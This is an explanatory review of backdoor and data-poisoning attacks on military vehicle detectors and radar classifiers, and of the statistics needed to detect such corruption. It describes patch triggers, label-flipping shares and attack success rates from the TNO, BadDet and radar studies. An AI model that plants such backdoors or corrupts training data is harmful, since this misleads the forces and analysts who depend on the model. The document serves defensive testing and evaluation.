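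Hammoud and Ghanem assume the attacker is a contractor who trains the model and has the customer's network design and data. The trigger, which is nearly invisible, must also be present in the digital image when the model is used. Liezenga and colleagues considered this improbable in a protected military system. The high success rates show what a network can learn from a small number of corrupted examples, but they don't measure how often an outsider who contaminates a public dataset would succeed.

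Other work gives reasons to discount the success rates in papers that introduce a new attack. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* retested earlier attacks and found that their success depended on the pair of classes involved. None of the attacks tested in *RPP* could easily keep a high success rate when both the corruption share and the trigger size were limited.

*RPP* also suggests that no defence is needed when an attack succeeds less than half the time. That threshold is hard to accept for a targeting system. If an attack succeeded 40 percent of the time, the model would label 40 of every 100 tanks carrying the trigger as something else, and a force that relied on it could badly underestimate the armour it faced.

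### Results on radar images

Research on backdoors in radar target recognition is recent. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, tested them on six types of classifier, using MSTAR and a set of satellite radar images of ships. They required each corrupted classifier to have an error rate on ordinary images close to that of a clean one. Judged on success rate and invisibility together, their method did better than five existing attacks. The weakness therefore extends to radar images and to several network designs.

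*Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in federated learning, where partners jointly train a shared model. An attacker controls some of the partners and corrupts their local images and labels. The backdoor can then spread through the shared model to everyone who uses it.

Attacks are harder to detect with radar images because of speckle, a grainy variation caused by the way radar waves combine. Speckle makes honest partners' updates differ, and checks for unusual updates can mistake those differences for an attack. Hou and colleagues propose a defence that accounts for speckle. On MSTAR and a set of ship images, it gave higher accuracy on clean images and a lower attack success rate than existing defences.

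Both studies rely partly on MSTAR. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, considers it an artificially easy test, partly because each scene contains a single object. On ATRNet-STAR, another radar dataset, Milligan found that moderately shifting or rotating the target made performance much worse. A corrupted classifier could therefore keep its high accuracy on ordinary MSTAR images even if the corruption had made it worse at recognising vehicles in harder ones.

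## What has been measured on military targets, and does it carry over to the field?

Most published success rates for backdoors come from everyday photographs or cropped radar images. Liezenga and colleagues tested a backdoor on a task closer to what a military detector does, which was to find and identify tanks, trucks and civilian cars in whole scenes. The corrupted detectors mistook many vehicles for military trucks, but the wrong labels in the training data probably caused most of these errors, and the patch meant to trigger them had little effect.

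### The TNO experiment

The team collected 1,456 public images containing 2,438 marked objects, each a civilian car, a military truck or a military tank. They trained two pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, for 30 more passes each on these images.

For the corrupted versions, they added a patch to the corner of 20, 30 or 40 percent of the training images and relabelled every object in those images as "military truck". They then tested each detector on two copies of the test set, one without the patch and one with it on every image. An attack counted as successful if the detector misidentified a patched sample as a truck. The team tried nine patch sizes, so each table row for a corrupted version summarises nine results.

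| Detector | Share of images corrupted | Mean F1, images without patch | Attack success, range | Attack success, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2% | not reported | not reported |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77–86% | 17–29% | 22% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62–75% | 35–52% | 43% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9% | not reported | not reported |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 88–92% | 5–10% | 8% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 80–86% | 17–39% | 23% |
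| YOLOv10 | 40% | 65–77% | 37–50% | 43% |

With a fifth of the images corrupted, the attack worked at most one time in ten. With two fifths corrupted, it worked up to half the time, but YOLOv10's F1 also fell by 18 to 30 points, which any test with correct labels would show. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military detectors are vulnerable to the attack but that the attack is still underdeveloped. They add that an attacker would need trial and error to find working settings and would presumably have no opportunity for it.

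The success rate also counts both tanks and civilian cars misidentified as military trucks, and the published figures don't show how many of the errors involved cars.

### Was it the patch?

A detector that misclassifies many tanks as trucks will do so with or without a patch, and each such error on a patched image counts as a successful attack. Liezenga and colleagues report that their detectors often classified objects as trucks at about the same rate on clean images as on patched ones, and sometimes at a higher rate on clean images. In those cases, subtracting the clean-image rate leaves little or no effect to attribute to the patch. They describe this pattern without giving the clean-image rate for each setting, so readers can't do the subtraction exactly.

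Their published figures are consistent with this. Attack success did not rise with patch size, even though the largest patch had 25 times the area of the smallest. It rose with the share of wrong labels, by almost the same amount in two different detectors. For YOLOv10, attack success also tended to be higher where the detector did worse on clean images, probably because both measures reflected the same damage. For example, when 30 percent of labels were wrong, the detector with the lowest F1 had the highest attack success, and at 40 percent the one with the highest F1 had the lowest.

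Wrong labels alone could cause this, as in the earlier example of cars labelled as tanks. At a 20 percent share, a detector that ignored the patch but had learned the labels perfectly would call a vehicle a truck if it had more than a 37.5 percent chance of being one. The cut-off falls to 29 percent at a 30 percent share and to 17 percent at a 40 percent share. A detector that used the patch could avoid this error on clean images, since the patch shows which training labels to expect. The large fall in F1 therefore suggests that the detectors had mostly not learned what the patch meant.

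The highest attack success, 52 percent, doesn't fit this pattern. It came from a YOLOv3 detector with the second-best F1 of the nine detectors at the same corruption share. Perhaps that detector did learn to respond to the patch, or perhaps the result was due to chance. To find out, a tester would need that detector's error rate without the patch and a clean detector's error rate with it.

Chance could account for much of the variation. The paper reports neither the size of its test set nor the number of repeated runs. If patch size makes no difference, the nine results in each row can serve as rough repeats. For YOLOv10 at a 30 percent share, eight results lie between 17 and 24 percent and the ninth is 39 percent. The 39 percent result came from the smallest patch, so it is more plausibly due to a lucky training run than to an especially effective patch. The number of test images adds further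 uncertainty. Liezenga and colleagues mention a validation subset of 99 images. If the test set was about that size, a measured rate of 23 percent would have a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points.

### Why the attack did better on civilian images

In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) introduced the attack that the TNO team adapted. They used two public collections of everyday photographs, VOC and the much larger COCO, and tried to make detectors mislabel objects as "person". With 30 percent of the images corrupted, the attack's success rate was 47 and 49 percent for two detectors on COCO and 62 percent for one of them on VOC. TNO's average success rate at the same share was 22 or 23 percent.

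For the remaining combination, YOLOv3 on VOC, the original table gives 75.7 percent, which Liezenga and colleagues use in their comparison. The figure may be a misprint, because the same table also gives 75.7 percent for a different version of the attack on the same detector and data, although the two versions' rates differ according to the text.

The gap is probably wider than the difference between these percentages, because Chan and colleagues used a stricter definition. They counted an object only if the trigger changed its class, which excludes objects the detector would have misclassified anyway. A wrong answer is also more likely to match the attacker's class by chance with TNO's three classes than with VOC's 20. The civilian detectors still lost less than a tenth of their performance on ordinary images, so they seem to have learned the trigger as a separate rule.

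The size of the datasets may explain part of the difference. Thirty percent of TNO's training set is fewer than 437 images, the figure for its whole collection, while thirty percent of COCO is tens of thousands. If a detector needs a certain number of examples to learn a trigger, a small military dataset could make a backdoor harder to plant but leave the detector just as vulnerable to damage from wrong labels. The comparison can't confirm this, since the two experiments also differ in classes, images and training.

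Liezenga and colleagues studied patches because an opponent might fix one to a tank or a building, but they tested only the version in which one mark in the corner of an image is supposed to change the class of every object in it. Chan and colleagues also tested a version closer to the tank or building case, in which each object has its own mark. It succeeded more often than the single-mark version for three of their four combinations of detector and dataset. In another version, the marked object disappears from the detector's output. With 20 percent of the training images corrupted, this worked 55 to 80 percent of the time, compared with under 5 percent for clean detectors shown the same mark. That control makes the result more convincing than TNO's, and the error would matter to a force trying to find an opponent's tanks.

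Later work has made such attacks stronger on civilian data. *BadDet+* (2026) reports success rates of 97 to 99 percent on COCO with three detectors, two of which lost only about a point of mean average precision. TNO's weak result comes from one attack on one small dataset, so it doesn't show that military detectors resist backdoors.

The original experiments also show that corruption in a pretrained model can survive retraining. Chan and colleagues took detectors corrupted on COCO and trained them further on clean VOC images, much as a military developer would fine-tune a public model. After retraining, the attack that changes every object's class fell from 47 and 49 percent success to about 14 percent, but the attack that makes objects disappear still worked 51 to 63 percent of the time. Results again varied by class. The class-changing attacks still made the detectors label 38 percent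 of cars as people but only 5 percent of televisions, perhaps because the two datasets define "television" differently.

### What laboratory datasets stand for

TNO's images come from public websites, mostly show large objects, and were mostly taken from the ground, whereas drone images show small objects from above. The team also inserted its patches digitally, so it is not known whether a printed patch photographed in the field would have the same effect. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and call for larger, more representative datasets.

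Radar research has a similar problem with the MSTAR dataset. Models reach about 99 percent accuracy on its standard test, but most of the public images come from one location and show the vehicle centred on open grass, at nearly the same viewing angle. The cropping also helps, because models don't have to find the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger radar scenes, where it had to find and name each one, and its mean average precision was 57 percent. That score isn't comparable with classification accuracy, but it indicates how much of the task the standard test leaves out.

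Milligan reports accuracies of 93 percent on MSTAR and 41 percent on the harder ATRNet-STAR. He describes the paper as work in progress, and the comparison has serious problems. Milligan states that the same trained network produced both results, but the MSTAR table lists seven classes and the ATRNet-STAR table lists ten, including the T-72 tank and three armoured vehicles that are missing from the MSTAR table. A classifier can't output a class it was never trained to assign, so the two tables can't come from one unchanged network.

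It is also unclear what the harder dataset was. Milligan cites a 2020 report from a US Air Force laboratory, but the available ATRNet-STAR is a Chinese dataset from 2025. Both its creators and *SAR-GTR* (2025), which uses it, describe its contents as civilian vehicles. The ten military classes in Milligan's second table are those of MSTAR, so the test may have used altered MSTAR images or a mixture of the two datasets. Until the dataset is identified, the fall from 93 to 41 percent is weak evidence about anything beyond MSTAR.

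The Chinese dataset provides much better evidence for the same general point. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, used airborne radar to take over 194,000 images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. They trained each model design several times, each time leaving certain conditions out of the training images and then testing on them. The table gives the results for SARATR-X, which had the highest accuracy when training and test conditions matched.

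| Conditions in the test | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| Different radar frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2% |
| Different orientation of the radar waves | 24,361 | 84.6% |
| Radar looking down more steeply | 24,361 | 39.9% |
| Vehicle seen from other sides | 18,636 | 26.4% |
| City, factory and woodland instead of open ground | 19,584 | 19.5% |

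The models for the harder tests had fewer training images, which explains some but not most of the loss. In the two rows with the same number of training images, the model scored 84.6 percent when the orientation of the waves changed and 39.9 percent when the viewing angle changed. In woodland, where trees partly hide the vehicles and add their own reflections, accuracy was 2.7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing among 40 types.

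These tests may be more demanding than a military user needs. Some of the 40 types are similar small cars from different makers, and a model that confuses them might still tell a car from a tank. Liu and colleagues also deliberately made the training and test conditions very different. An armed force that expected to fight in woodland would try to include it in its training images. But it may have only a few pictures of an opponent's newest vehicle, all from one angle.

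### The Air Force model that was confidently wrong

In one frequently repeated example, a US Air Force targeting model supposedly had an accuracy of 90 percent that turned out to be 25 percent. The source is *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article from the military news site Defense One that reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental program. Slashdot passed the article on in December 2021 under the title *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding*.

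Simpson said that the algorithm first received data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The 90 percent was the algorithm's own confidence in those answers. The article does not report a fall in accuracy from 90 to 25 percent, since it gives no rate for the program's earlier performance and says only that it did well under perfect conditions.

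The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is itself a serious fault. If most of the wrong answers had scores near 0.9, a decision threshold of 0.8 would have accepted most of them. An operator who trusted the scores would have had no warning that the new sensor was a problem.

Simpson blamed "the wrong training data", which in context means data that didn't represent the new task rather than corrupted data. The labels may all have been correct. The example has little value as a measurement because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, and the article omits how many images the Air Force used and what the wrong answers were. It is useful as an official's account of a failure like the one Liu and colleagues measured when they changed the viewing angle.

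### Changed conditions and corrupted labels compared

The TNO experiment and the Chinese radar tests both used YOLOv10, so their results can be roughly compared. With 40 percent of its training images corrupted, YOLOv10's average F1 on TNO's clean test images was 69 percent, about 26 points lower than when it was trained on clean images. In the radar tests, its mean average precision fell by 70 points, from 91.7 percent on familiar terrain to 21.5 percent on unfamiliar terrain. The scores, sensors and numbers of classes differ, so the ratio between the two losses means little. Still, an ordinary change of terrain can evidently reduce a detector's accuracy more than very heavy corruption of its training data does.

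A developer is unlikely to overlook wrong labels on 40 percent of the images, whereas every force that deploys a model will eventually use it somewhere new. That doesn't make corruption less important, because average scores understate what directed corruption can do. A successful backdoor hardly changes the average but can cause the specific error an opponent wants, which a change of terrain would do only by chance. Commanders also usually know when they have moved to a new region or switched sensors, and can treat the model's output with more caution, but they get no such warning when the training data has been corrupted.

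Corrupted training data and unfamiliar field conditions may also interact. Labelling errors in one direction mainly affect ambiguous objects, and unfamiliar conditions make more objects ambiguous. A model trained on such errors might therefore mistake few cars for trucks in clear images but many in haze. Corruption could also add fewer errors in the field, because a model that is right only 25 percent of the time there has few correct answers to lose.

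To measure how corrupted training data affects a model in a new place, a tester would train clean and corrupted models and test both in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Liezenga and colleagues corrupted the labels but kept the conditions the same, while Liu and colleagues changed the conditions without corrupting the labels. The two results can't be added together to predict how a corrupted model would perform in a new place.

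### Why a field error rarely reveals its cause

When a detector labels a civilian car as a tank, the output looks the same whether the cause was an unfamiliar camera angle, a careless annotator or interference by an opponent. Analysts in the field often can't tell that the label was wrong, because the site may never be visited.

A high error rate over many objects helps less than one might expect, because clean models also fail in new places. In an invented example, investigators think there is a 5 percent chance that a model learned from corrupted data. In a new region, it names 20 percent of cars as tanks. They estimate that a corrupted model would have a rate at least that high there with 80 percent probability, and a clean one with 60 percent. The chance that the model is corrupted then rises only from 5 to 6.6 percent:

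0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.066

The same error rate would be much stronger evidence of corruption if it occurred on images like those in training. If a clean model would have that error rate on such images only 1 percent of the time, and a corrupted one 50 percent of the time, the chance of corruption rises to 72 percent. Investigators who suspect corruption should therefore test the model on images like those in training, with checked labels, before they draw conclusions from its failures in the field.

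Error patterns can give further clues to the cause. If a model labels cars as tanks only when a certain marking is visible, and a clean model doesn't, it is reasonable to suspect a backdoor. If accuracy falls for every class as the camera angle steepens, the angle is the likelier cause. Many real cases would fall between these two.

### Would an attack work outside the laboratory?

Attacks can also weaken in the field, and Zhang and colleagues argue that defence planners should judge them by what an opponent could carry out. They propose asking whether the opponent wants to interfere with a particular mission, what it could plausibly do, what that would cost, and how easily the defender could respond, none of which can be learned from a high success rate in a paper.

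The team tested the argument with a drone, a Jeep and printed patches designed to make detectors miss the vehicle. These were evasion attacks on clean models, and the attackers knew everything about the models. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, they confused the detectors at some heights, but above about 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. For surveillance from much greater distances, the team estimated that a patch might have to be as large as a football field, which would be too big to use on a moving vehicle.

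In radar images, simulated reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 percent. Retraining the detector on similar examples restored it to 56 percent. The bright reflections would also have drawn an analyst's attention. Simple methods can do more damage than sophisticated ones. In tests on voice recordings, an elaborate attack reduced a system's success at identifying speakers from 82 to 70 percent, while lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 percent.

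The study's estimate of how often a detector would identify a vehicle despite a patch depends on a doubtful assumption, stated in a note, that errors in different video frames are independent. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if the patch fooled the detector in 99 percent of frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds (one frame in 100 at 30 frames per second), which would be enough to track it. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the correct ones would probably come in clusters, with long gaps between them.

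Only part of this case carries over to corrupted training data. The limit on what a camera can resolve applies to a backdoor's visible trigger as much as to any other patch. But an attacker has less need for detailed knowledge of the finished model, because the corrupted examples teach it to respond to the trigger. For corruption that works without a trigger, the practical obstacle is getting bad examples into the training set. To corrupt the shares of the data that TNO tested, an outsider would have to change the labels on hundreds of images in a collection of 1,456 without anyone noticing. A labelling contractor could do this much more easily, even by accident.

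### Systems that outsiders can't test

A reassuring public study may not apply to military systems it didn't examine, and the study by Zhang and colleagues has this limitation. They analysed hypothetical systems, limited part of the work to topics they could discuss at an unclassified level, and tested their ideas about attackers' knowledge on a small model that classified everyday pictures. They warn that results may differ from case to case and recommend that the Pentagon run similar studies on the models it uses.

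The reply is sound, but it applies equally to alarming studies. A classified detector might have expert annotators, a second sensor to check its answers and far more training images than TNO's. It might instead have been trained on a few dozen pictures of a rare missile launcher, all labelled by one person. Outsiders don't know how much of its data came from public sources or how thoroughly anyone reviewed the labels, and these facts determine whether an attack would be feasible. The lack of public information isn't evidence that the system is safe or that it is vulnerable.

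Some findings should hold for classified models as well as public ones. If a camera can't resolve a mark, neither kind of model can detect it, and no training procedure can identify a wrong label without other information about the object. But TNO's 43 percent attack success and the 20 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain depend on particular images, classes and training procedures, so neither is a usable estimate for a fielded system. An armed force could get its own figures by deliberately corrupting a copy of its training data, training models on it, and testing them on images from the places where it expects to operate.

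## How large a test is needed to see the effect, and what can it miss?

Testers measure the effect of corruption as the difference between two misidentification rates, each estimated from a limited number of objects. If a model labels 9 of 300 civilian cars as tanks, the measured rate is 3 percent, but another 300 cars from the same region might have produced 5 errors or 14. A test with too few cars can easily miss a doubling of the error rate.

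When a test measures how often one class is mistaken for another, only objects that truly belong to the first class count towards the sample size. A test set of 10,000 objects gives little information about cars misidentified as tanks if only 100 of the objects are cars.

### The range around a measured rate

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. The Wilson interval, which Penquitt and colleagues used for their counts of missing boxes, works well for rates near zero. If p is the measured rate, n the number of objects and z = 1.96 (the value for 95 percent confidence), the interval is:

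(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 errors in 300, the calculation goes as follows:

- Centre: (0.03 + 0.0064) / 1.0128 = 0.036
- Margin: 1.96 × √(0.000097 + 0.0000107) / 1.0128 = 0.020

With 9 errors in 300, the Wilson interval runs from about 1.6 to 5.6 percent. It extends further above the observed 3 percent than below because a true rate of 5 percent is more likely to produce 9 errors than a true rate of 1 percent. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.1 to 4.9 percent. With 1 error in 300, that formula puts the lower end below zero, which is impossible for an error rate, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9 percent.

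Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cars. With 36 errors in 1,200 cars, the measured rate is again 3 percent, and the interval is 2.2 to 4.1 percent.

### When a test finds no errors

If a model misidentifies none of 300 cars, its true error rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, the chance of getting 300 cars right in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. The rule of three puts the upper limit of the true error rate, at 95 percent confidence, at about 3/n after n trials without an error. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 cars without an error.

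Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models. Kaur calculates that requiring 299 trials with no harmful output is enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model with a 1 percent harm rate below 5 percent.

Error-free results are much weaker evidence when the errors are rare. If the error rate is either 1 percent or 0.5 percent, 458 error-free trials shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. If it is either 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent, 520 error-free trials shift them by a factor of only 1.3. A rate of 0.1 percent may still matter to a force that monitors a city, because 100 out of 100,000 cars would be misidentified as tanks.

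### Telling 2 percent from 4 percent

Before a test, the tester can calculate how many cars it needs. The calculation requires the size of the rise to be detected and two error risks. A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Its power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, and testers often aim for 80 percent. If p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates, the number of independent cars per model is approximately:

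n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For a rise from 2 to 4 percent:

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

| True rise in cars misidentified as tanks | Cars needed per model |
|---|---|
| 2% to 5% | 590 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% to 2.1% | 315,000 |

Conti's claim that corruption "may statistically increase" misidentification would be true of the last row, but hardly any force could collect enough images to confirm it.

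Common test sets are too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the error rate. The MSTAR test set that Fu and colleagues used has 2,425 images of ten vehicle types, or roughly 240 of each. If corruption raised the rate at which a model misidentified one type as another from 2 to 4 percent, a test with 240 images of that type would detect the increase only about 25 percent of the time. With 100 objects per model, the chance is about 13 percent.

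Small tests also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 100 cars per model, a measured rise must be at least 4 percentage points to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the true rise is 2 points, a tester who reports only significant results will report at least twice that.

A result that isn't significant therefore doesn't show that a model is unharmed. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) describes a noninferiority test for that purpose. The tester first states the largest acceptable loss, then checks whether the data rule out a larger one. Suppose a developer has added a public dataset to the training images and wants to show that the rate has risen by less than 1 percentage point. If the models trained with and without the dataset both have a true rate of 2 percent, the test needs about 2,400 cars per model for 80 percent power, with a 5 percent risk of passing a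 model whose rate has risen by the full point.

### Testing both models on the same images

The tester can use far fewer images by testing both models on the same cars. Some cars are hard for any model to identify, perhaps because a roof rack looks like a gun barrel. If the tester uses a separate set of cars for each model, one set can contain more of these hard cars by chance. Using the same cars for both models removes that difference.

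In this invented example, the clean model misidentifies 2 percent of 500 cars as tanks and the corrupted model 4 percent.

| | Corrupted model: tank | Corrupted model: not tank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model: tank | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Clean model: not tank | 13 | 477 | 490 |
| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

McNemar's test uses only the 16 cars on which the models disagree. If the models had the same error rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would then occur 2.1 percent of the time, so the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. If the same totals came from two separate sets of 500 cars, the probability would be 6.4 percent, and the difference wouldn't be significant.

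With this much overlap between the models' errors, about 630 cars would give 80 percent power, compared with 1,140 for each model in separate tests. If the errors overlapped no more than chance would produce, the test would need about 1,140 cars, but both models would be tested on the same cars, so only half as many would need labelling as in separate tests.

### Many frames of few vehicles

All these calculations assume independent objects, but neighbouring frames of a drone video are nearly identical. Twenty frames of the same car therefore give much less evidence than one frame each of twenty different cars.

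The design effect measures the loss. If each vehicle appears in m frames, and r is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same vehicle (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), then:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose a tester has 1,140 frames, 20 each of 57 cars, and the correlation is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.6 = 12.4, so the frames are equivalent to only about 92 independent cars. Longer videos would hardly help, because even with unlimited frames of these 57 cars, the effective sample size could not exceed 95 at this correlation.

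*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a medical example with 600 short recordings of brain activity, 20 from each of 30 people. If recordings from the same person have a correlation of 0.6, the 600 recordings carry about as much information as 48 independent cases. The safest count for a claim about new patients is 30, the number of people, which is also what the formula gives if all of a person's recordings agree.

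They add that the independent unit should match whatever will be new when the model is in use. For a model that will watch the same region next week, the unit might be the vehicle. For a model that will be used in a new region, 1,140 cars from a single region are in an important sense one observation, because they share the same roads, weather and light. Training and test data should be split by the same unit. If frames of one car appear in both, the test partly measures how well the model remembers that car.

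Several recent video studies take this approach. *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026), on detecting violence in video, calls pooling frames from the same video "pseudo-replication" and bases its comparisons on whole videos. *Social Signal Bench* (2026), which tests how well models recognise signals such as stress, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole recordings at random, with all their clips. In its simulations, an interval extended 17 percentage points either way with 10 recordings and 9 points with 40, and its width depended on the number of recordings rather than the number of clips.

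Hong and colleagues offer a formula that the tester can use without knowing the correlation. It adds up the results for each vehicle, then calculates the uncertainty from how much those totals differ between vehicles. It works for any smooth measure calculated from a confusion matrix, including F1, and for comparing two models on the same images. In their simulations, methods that ignored the grouping underestimated the uncertainty. The formula needs many independent groups, so it isn't much help to a tester with images from only four flights.

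### Searching every pair of classes

A tester who doesn't know which error an opponent wants to cause may check every possible one. With ten classes, there are 90 ways to mistake one class for another. Testing each at the 5 percent significance level would produce four or five false findings on average, even if corruption had no effect at all. If the 90 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 99 percent.

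The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. Each pair is then tested at a level of about 0.06 percent, so distinguishing 2 percent from 4 percent takes about 2,700 cars per model instead of 1,140. A tester can avoid most of this increase by naming a few important errors in advance, such as civilian cars misidentified as tanks. The tester can also search all 90 pairs on one set of images and retest the suspicious ones on a fresh set.

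The same problem arises when researchers try many settings, as Liezenga and colleagues did with patch sizes. The setting with the highest success rate would usually have a lower one if they repeated the experiment.

### Variation between training runs

In the earlier example of five clean and five corrupted models, the average rates were 2 and 5 percent, and the interval for the 3-point difference was 0.7 to 5.3 points. To calculate it, the tester treats each model as one observation:

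1. The standard deviation is 0.65 points among the clean models and 1.87 among the corrupted ones.
2. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary if the tester repeated all the training, is √(0.65²/5 + 1.87²/5) = 0.885 points.
3. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the multiplier is about 2.58 instead of 1.96.
4. The margin is 2.58 × 0.885 = 2.3 points on either side of 3.

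The 10,000 results in each group aren't independent, because they come from only five models classifying the same 2,000 cars. Pooling them as if they were, with 200 errors in 10,000 for clean training and 500 in 10,000 for corrupted training, gives a misleadingly narrow interval of 2.5 to 3.5 points, less than a quarter as wide.

More test cars would barely narrow the correct interval. The limited number of cars accounts for at most about 7 percent of the variance among the corrupted models, and differences in training account for the rest. Ten training runs of each kind would reduce the margin from 2.3 to about 1.4 points if the spread stayed the same.

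The interval of 0.7 to 5.3 points allows for variation between training runs but not for the choice of the 2,000 cars. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026 to introduce a document on statistics for AI evaluation called AI 800-3, similarly distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population needs a wider interval, and two models can differ significantly on the test questions but not on that population. NIST's examples are language models, but the reasoning also applies to images. A claim about cars in general should allow for the choice of both cars and training runs, for example by drawing both at random many times and recalculating the difference each time.

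### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose a test has two classes, car and tank, and 1 percent of the objects labelled "car" are really tanks. A model that is wrong 2 percent of the time on both classes will appear to be wrong about 3 percent of the time:

0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0296

The first term is the model's real mistakes on correctly labelled cars. The second is the tanks the model recognised correctly, which the test counts as errors because their labels are wrong. The calculation assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's mistakes.

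These extra errors hardly change the difference between the two models' measured rates, since they affect both. If the corrupted model's true rate is 4 percent, its measured rate is 4.9 percent, so the difference is still about 2 points. But the ratio of the rates falls from 2 to about 1.7, and the extra noise raises the number of cars needed from 1,140 to about 1,540 per model.

A small labelling error in a common class can distort the results for a rare class more than those for the common one. Suppose a test has 500 tanks and 100 cars, and annotators label 1 percent of the tanks as cars. Those 5 tanks make up nearly 5 percent of the objects labelled as cars. A model that mistakes 2 of the real cars for tanks and recognises all 5 mislabelled tanks will appear to misidentify 7 of 105 cars, or 6.7 percent, when its true error rate on cars is 2 percent.

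If the training and test labels contain the same errors, the model trained on corrupted data can score higher than the clean model, because the test marks some of the clean model's correct answers as wrong.

Test labels can omit many objects. When Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated four public datasets, the number of labelled objects rose by 60 percent in KITTI, 40 percent in COCO, 9 percent in Pascal VOC and 5 percent in Cityscapes. Most of the errors were missing boxes, and few were wrong class names.

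Much of the increase in KITTI came from small objects or from areas that the dataset's creators had marked as "don't care". When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which most annotators agreed, the number of missing boxes per 100 original labels fell from 57 to 2.4 in KITTI and from 44 to 7.3 in COCO.

Missing boxes don't directly raise the misidentification rate, because an unlabelled car isn't in the denominator. They can still distort it if annotators tend to overlook small or partly hidden cars, since the test will then contain too many easy ones.

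The re-annotation didn't reduce the share of wrong class names. Experts who checked samples found that 3.9 percent of the original names in COCO and 4.4 percent of the new ones were wrong, with margins of error of about 2.5 points. A comparison of the old and new annotations had found errors in only 0.7 percent of the original names. The two methods may use different definitions of an error, but a comparison also can't find a mistake that appears in both sets.

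Penquitt and colleagues also scored six detectors against the old and new labels. The table shows mean average precision for two of the datasets.

| Detector | COCO, old labels | COCO, new labels | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
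| YOLOv8-World v2 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

They describe the rankings as largely stable, which is fair for COCO, where only closely ranked models swap places. But in KITTI, Grounding DINO moves from fourth to first. The three detectors that had led by a wide margin were trained on KITTI's own labels, and had probably learned to ignore the same objects that its annotators ignored. Grounding DINO detects objects from text descriptions and didn't depend on those labels in the same way. KITTI is an extreme case because of its "don't care" areas, but it shows how much faults shared by training and test labels can inflate a model's score.

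A tester who suspects wrong labels can have experts review every object on which the label and the model disagree. The experts should also review a random sample of objects on which the two agree, because otherwise they will correct only the labels that count against the model. They shouldn't see the proposed class, since it can bias their choice. Penquitt and colleagues found that for kitchen objects in COCO, showing annotators a proposed class raised the share who chose it by about 17 percentage points, but they found no such bias in KITTI.

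### What a larger test can't find

A backdoored detector usually works normally on objects without the trigger, so even a test with a million images of such objects would give no information about its error rate on objects with the trigger.

Kaur's formula expresses this exactly. Let q₁ be the chance that one test object produces the error if the model has a backdoor, and q₀ the chance if it doesn't. After n objects without an error, the odds that the model has a backdoor change by this factor:

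((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

If the trigger is absent, q₁ and q₀ are practically equal. The factor is then 1 however large n is, so the result is no evidence either way. If the trigger is present, a few images may be enough. With Kaur's illustrative values of 0.9 and 0.1, a single trial without an error divides the odds by nine. But testers usually don't know the trigger.

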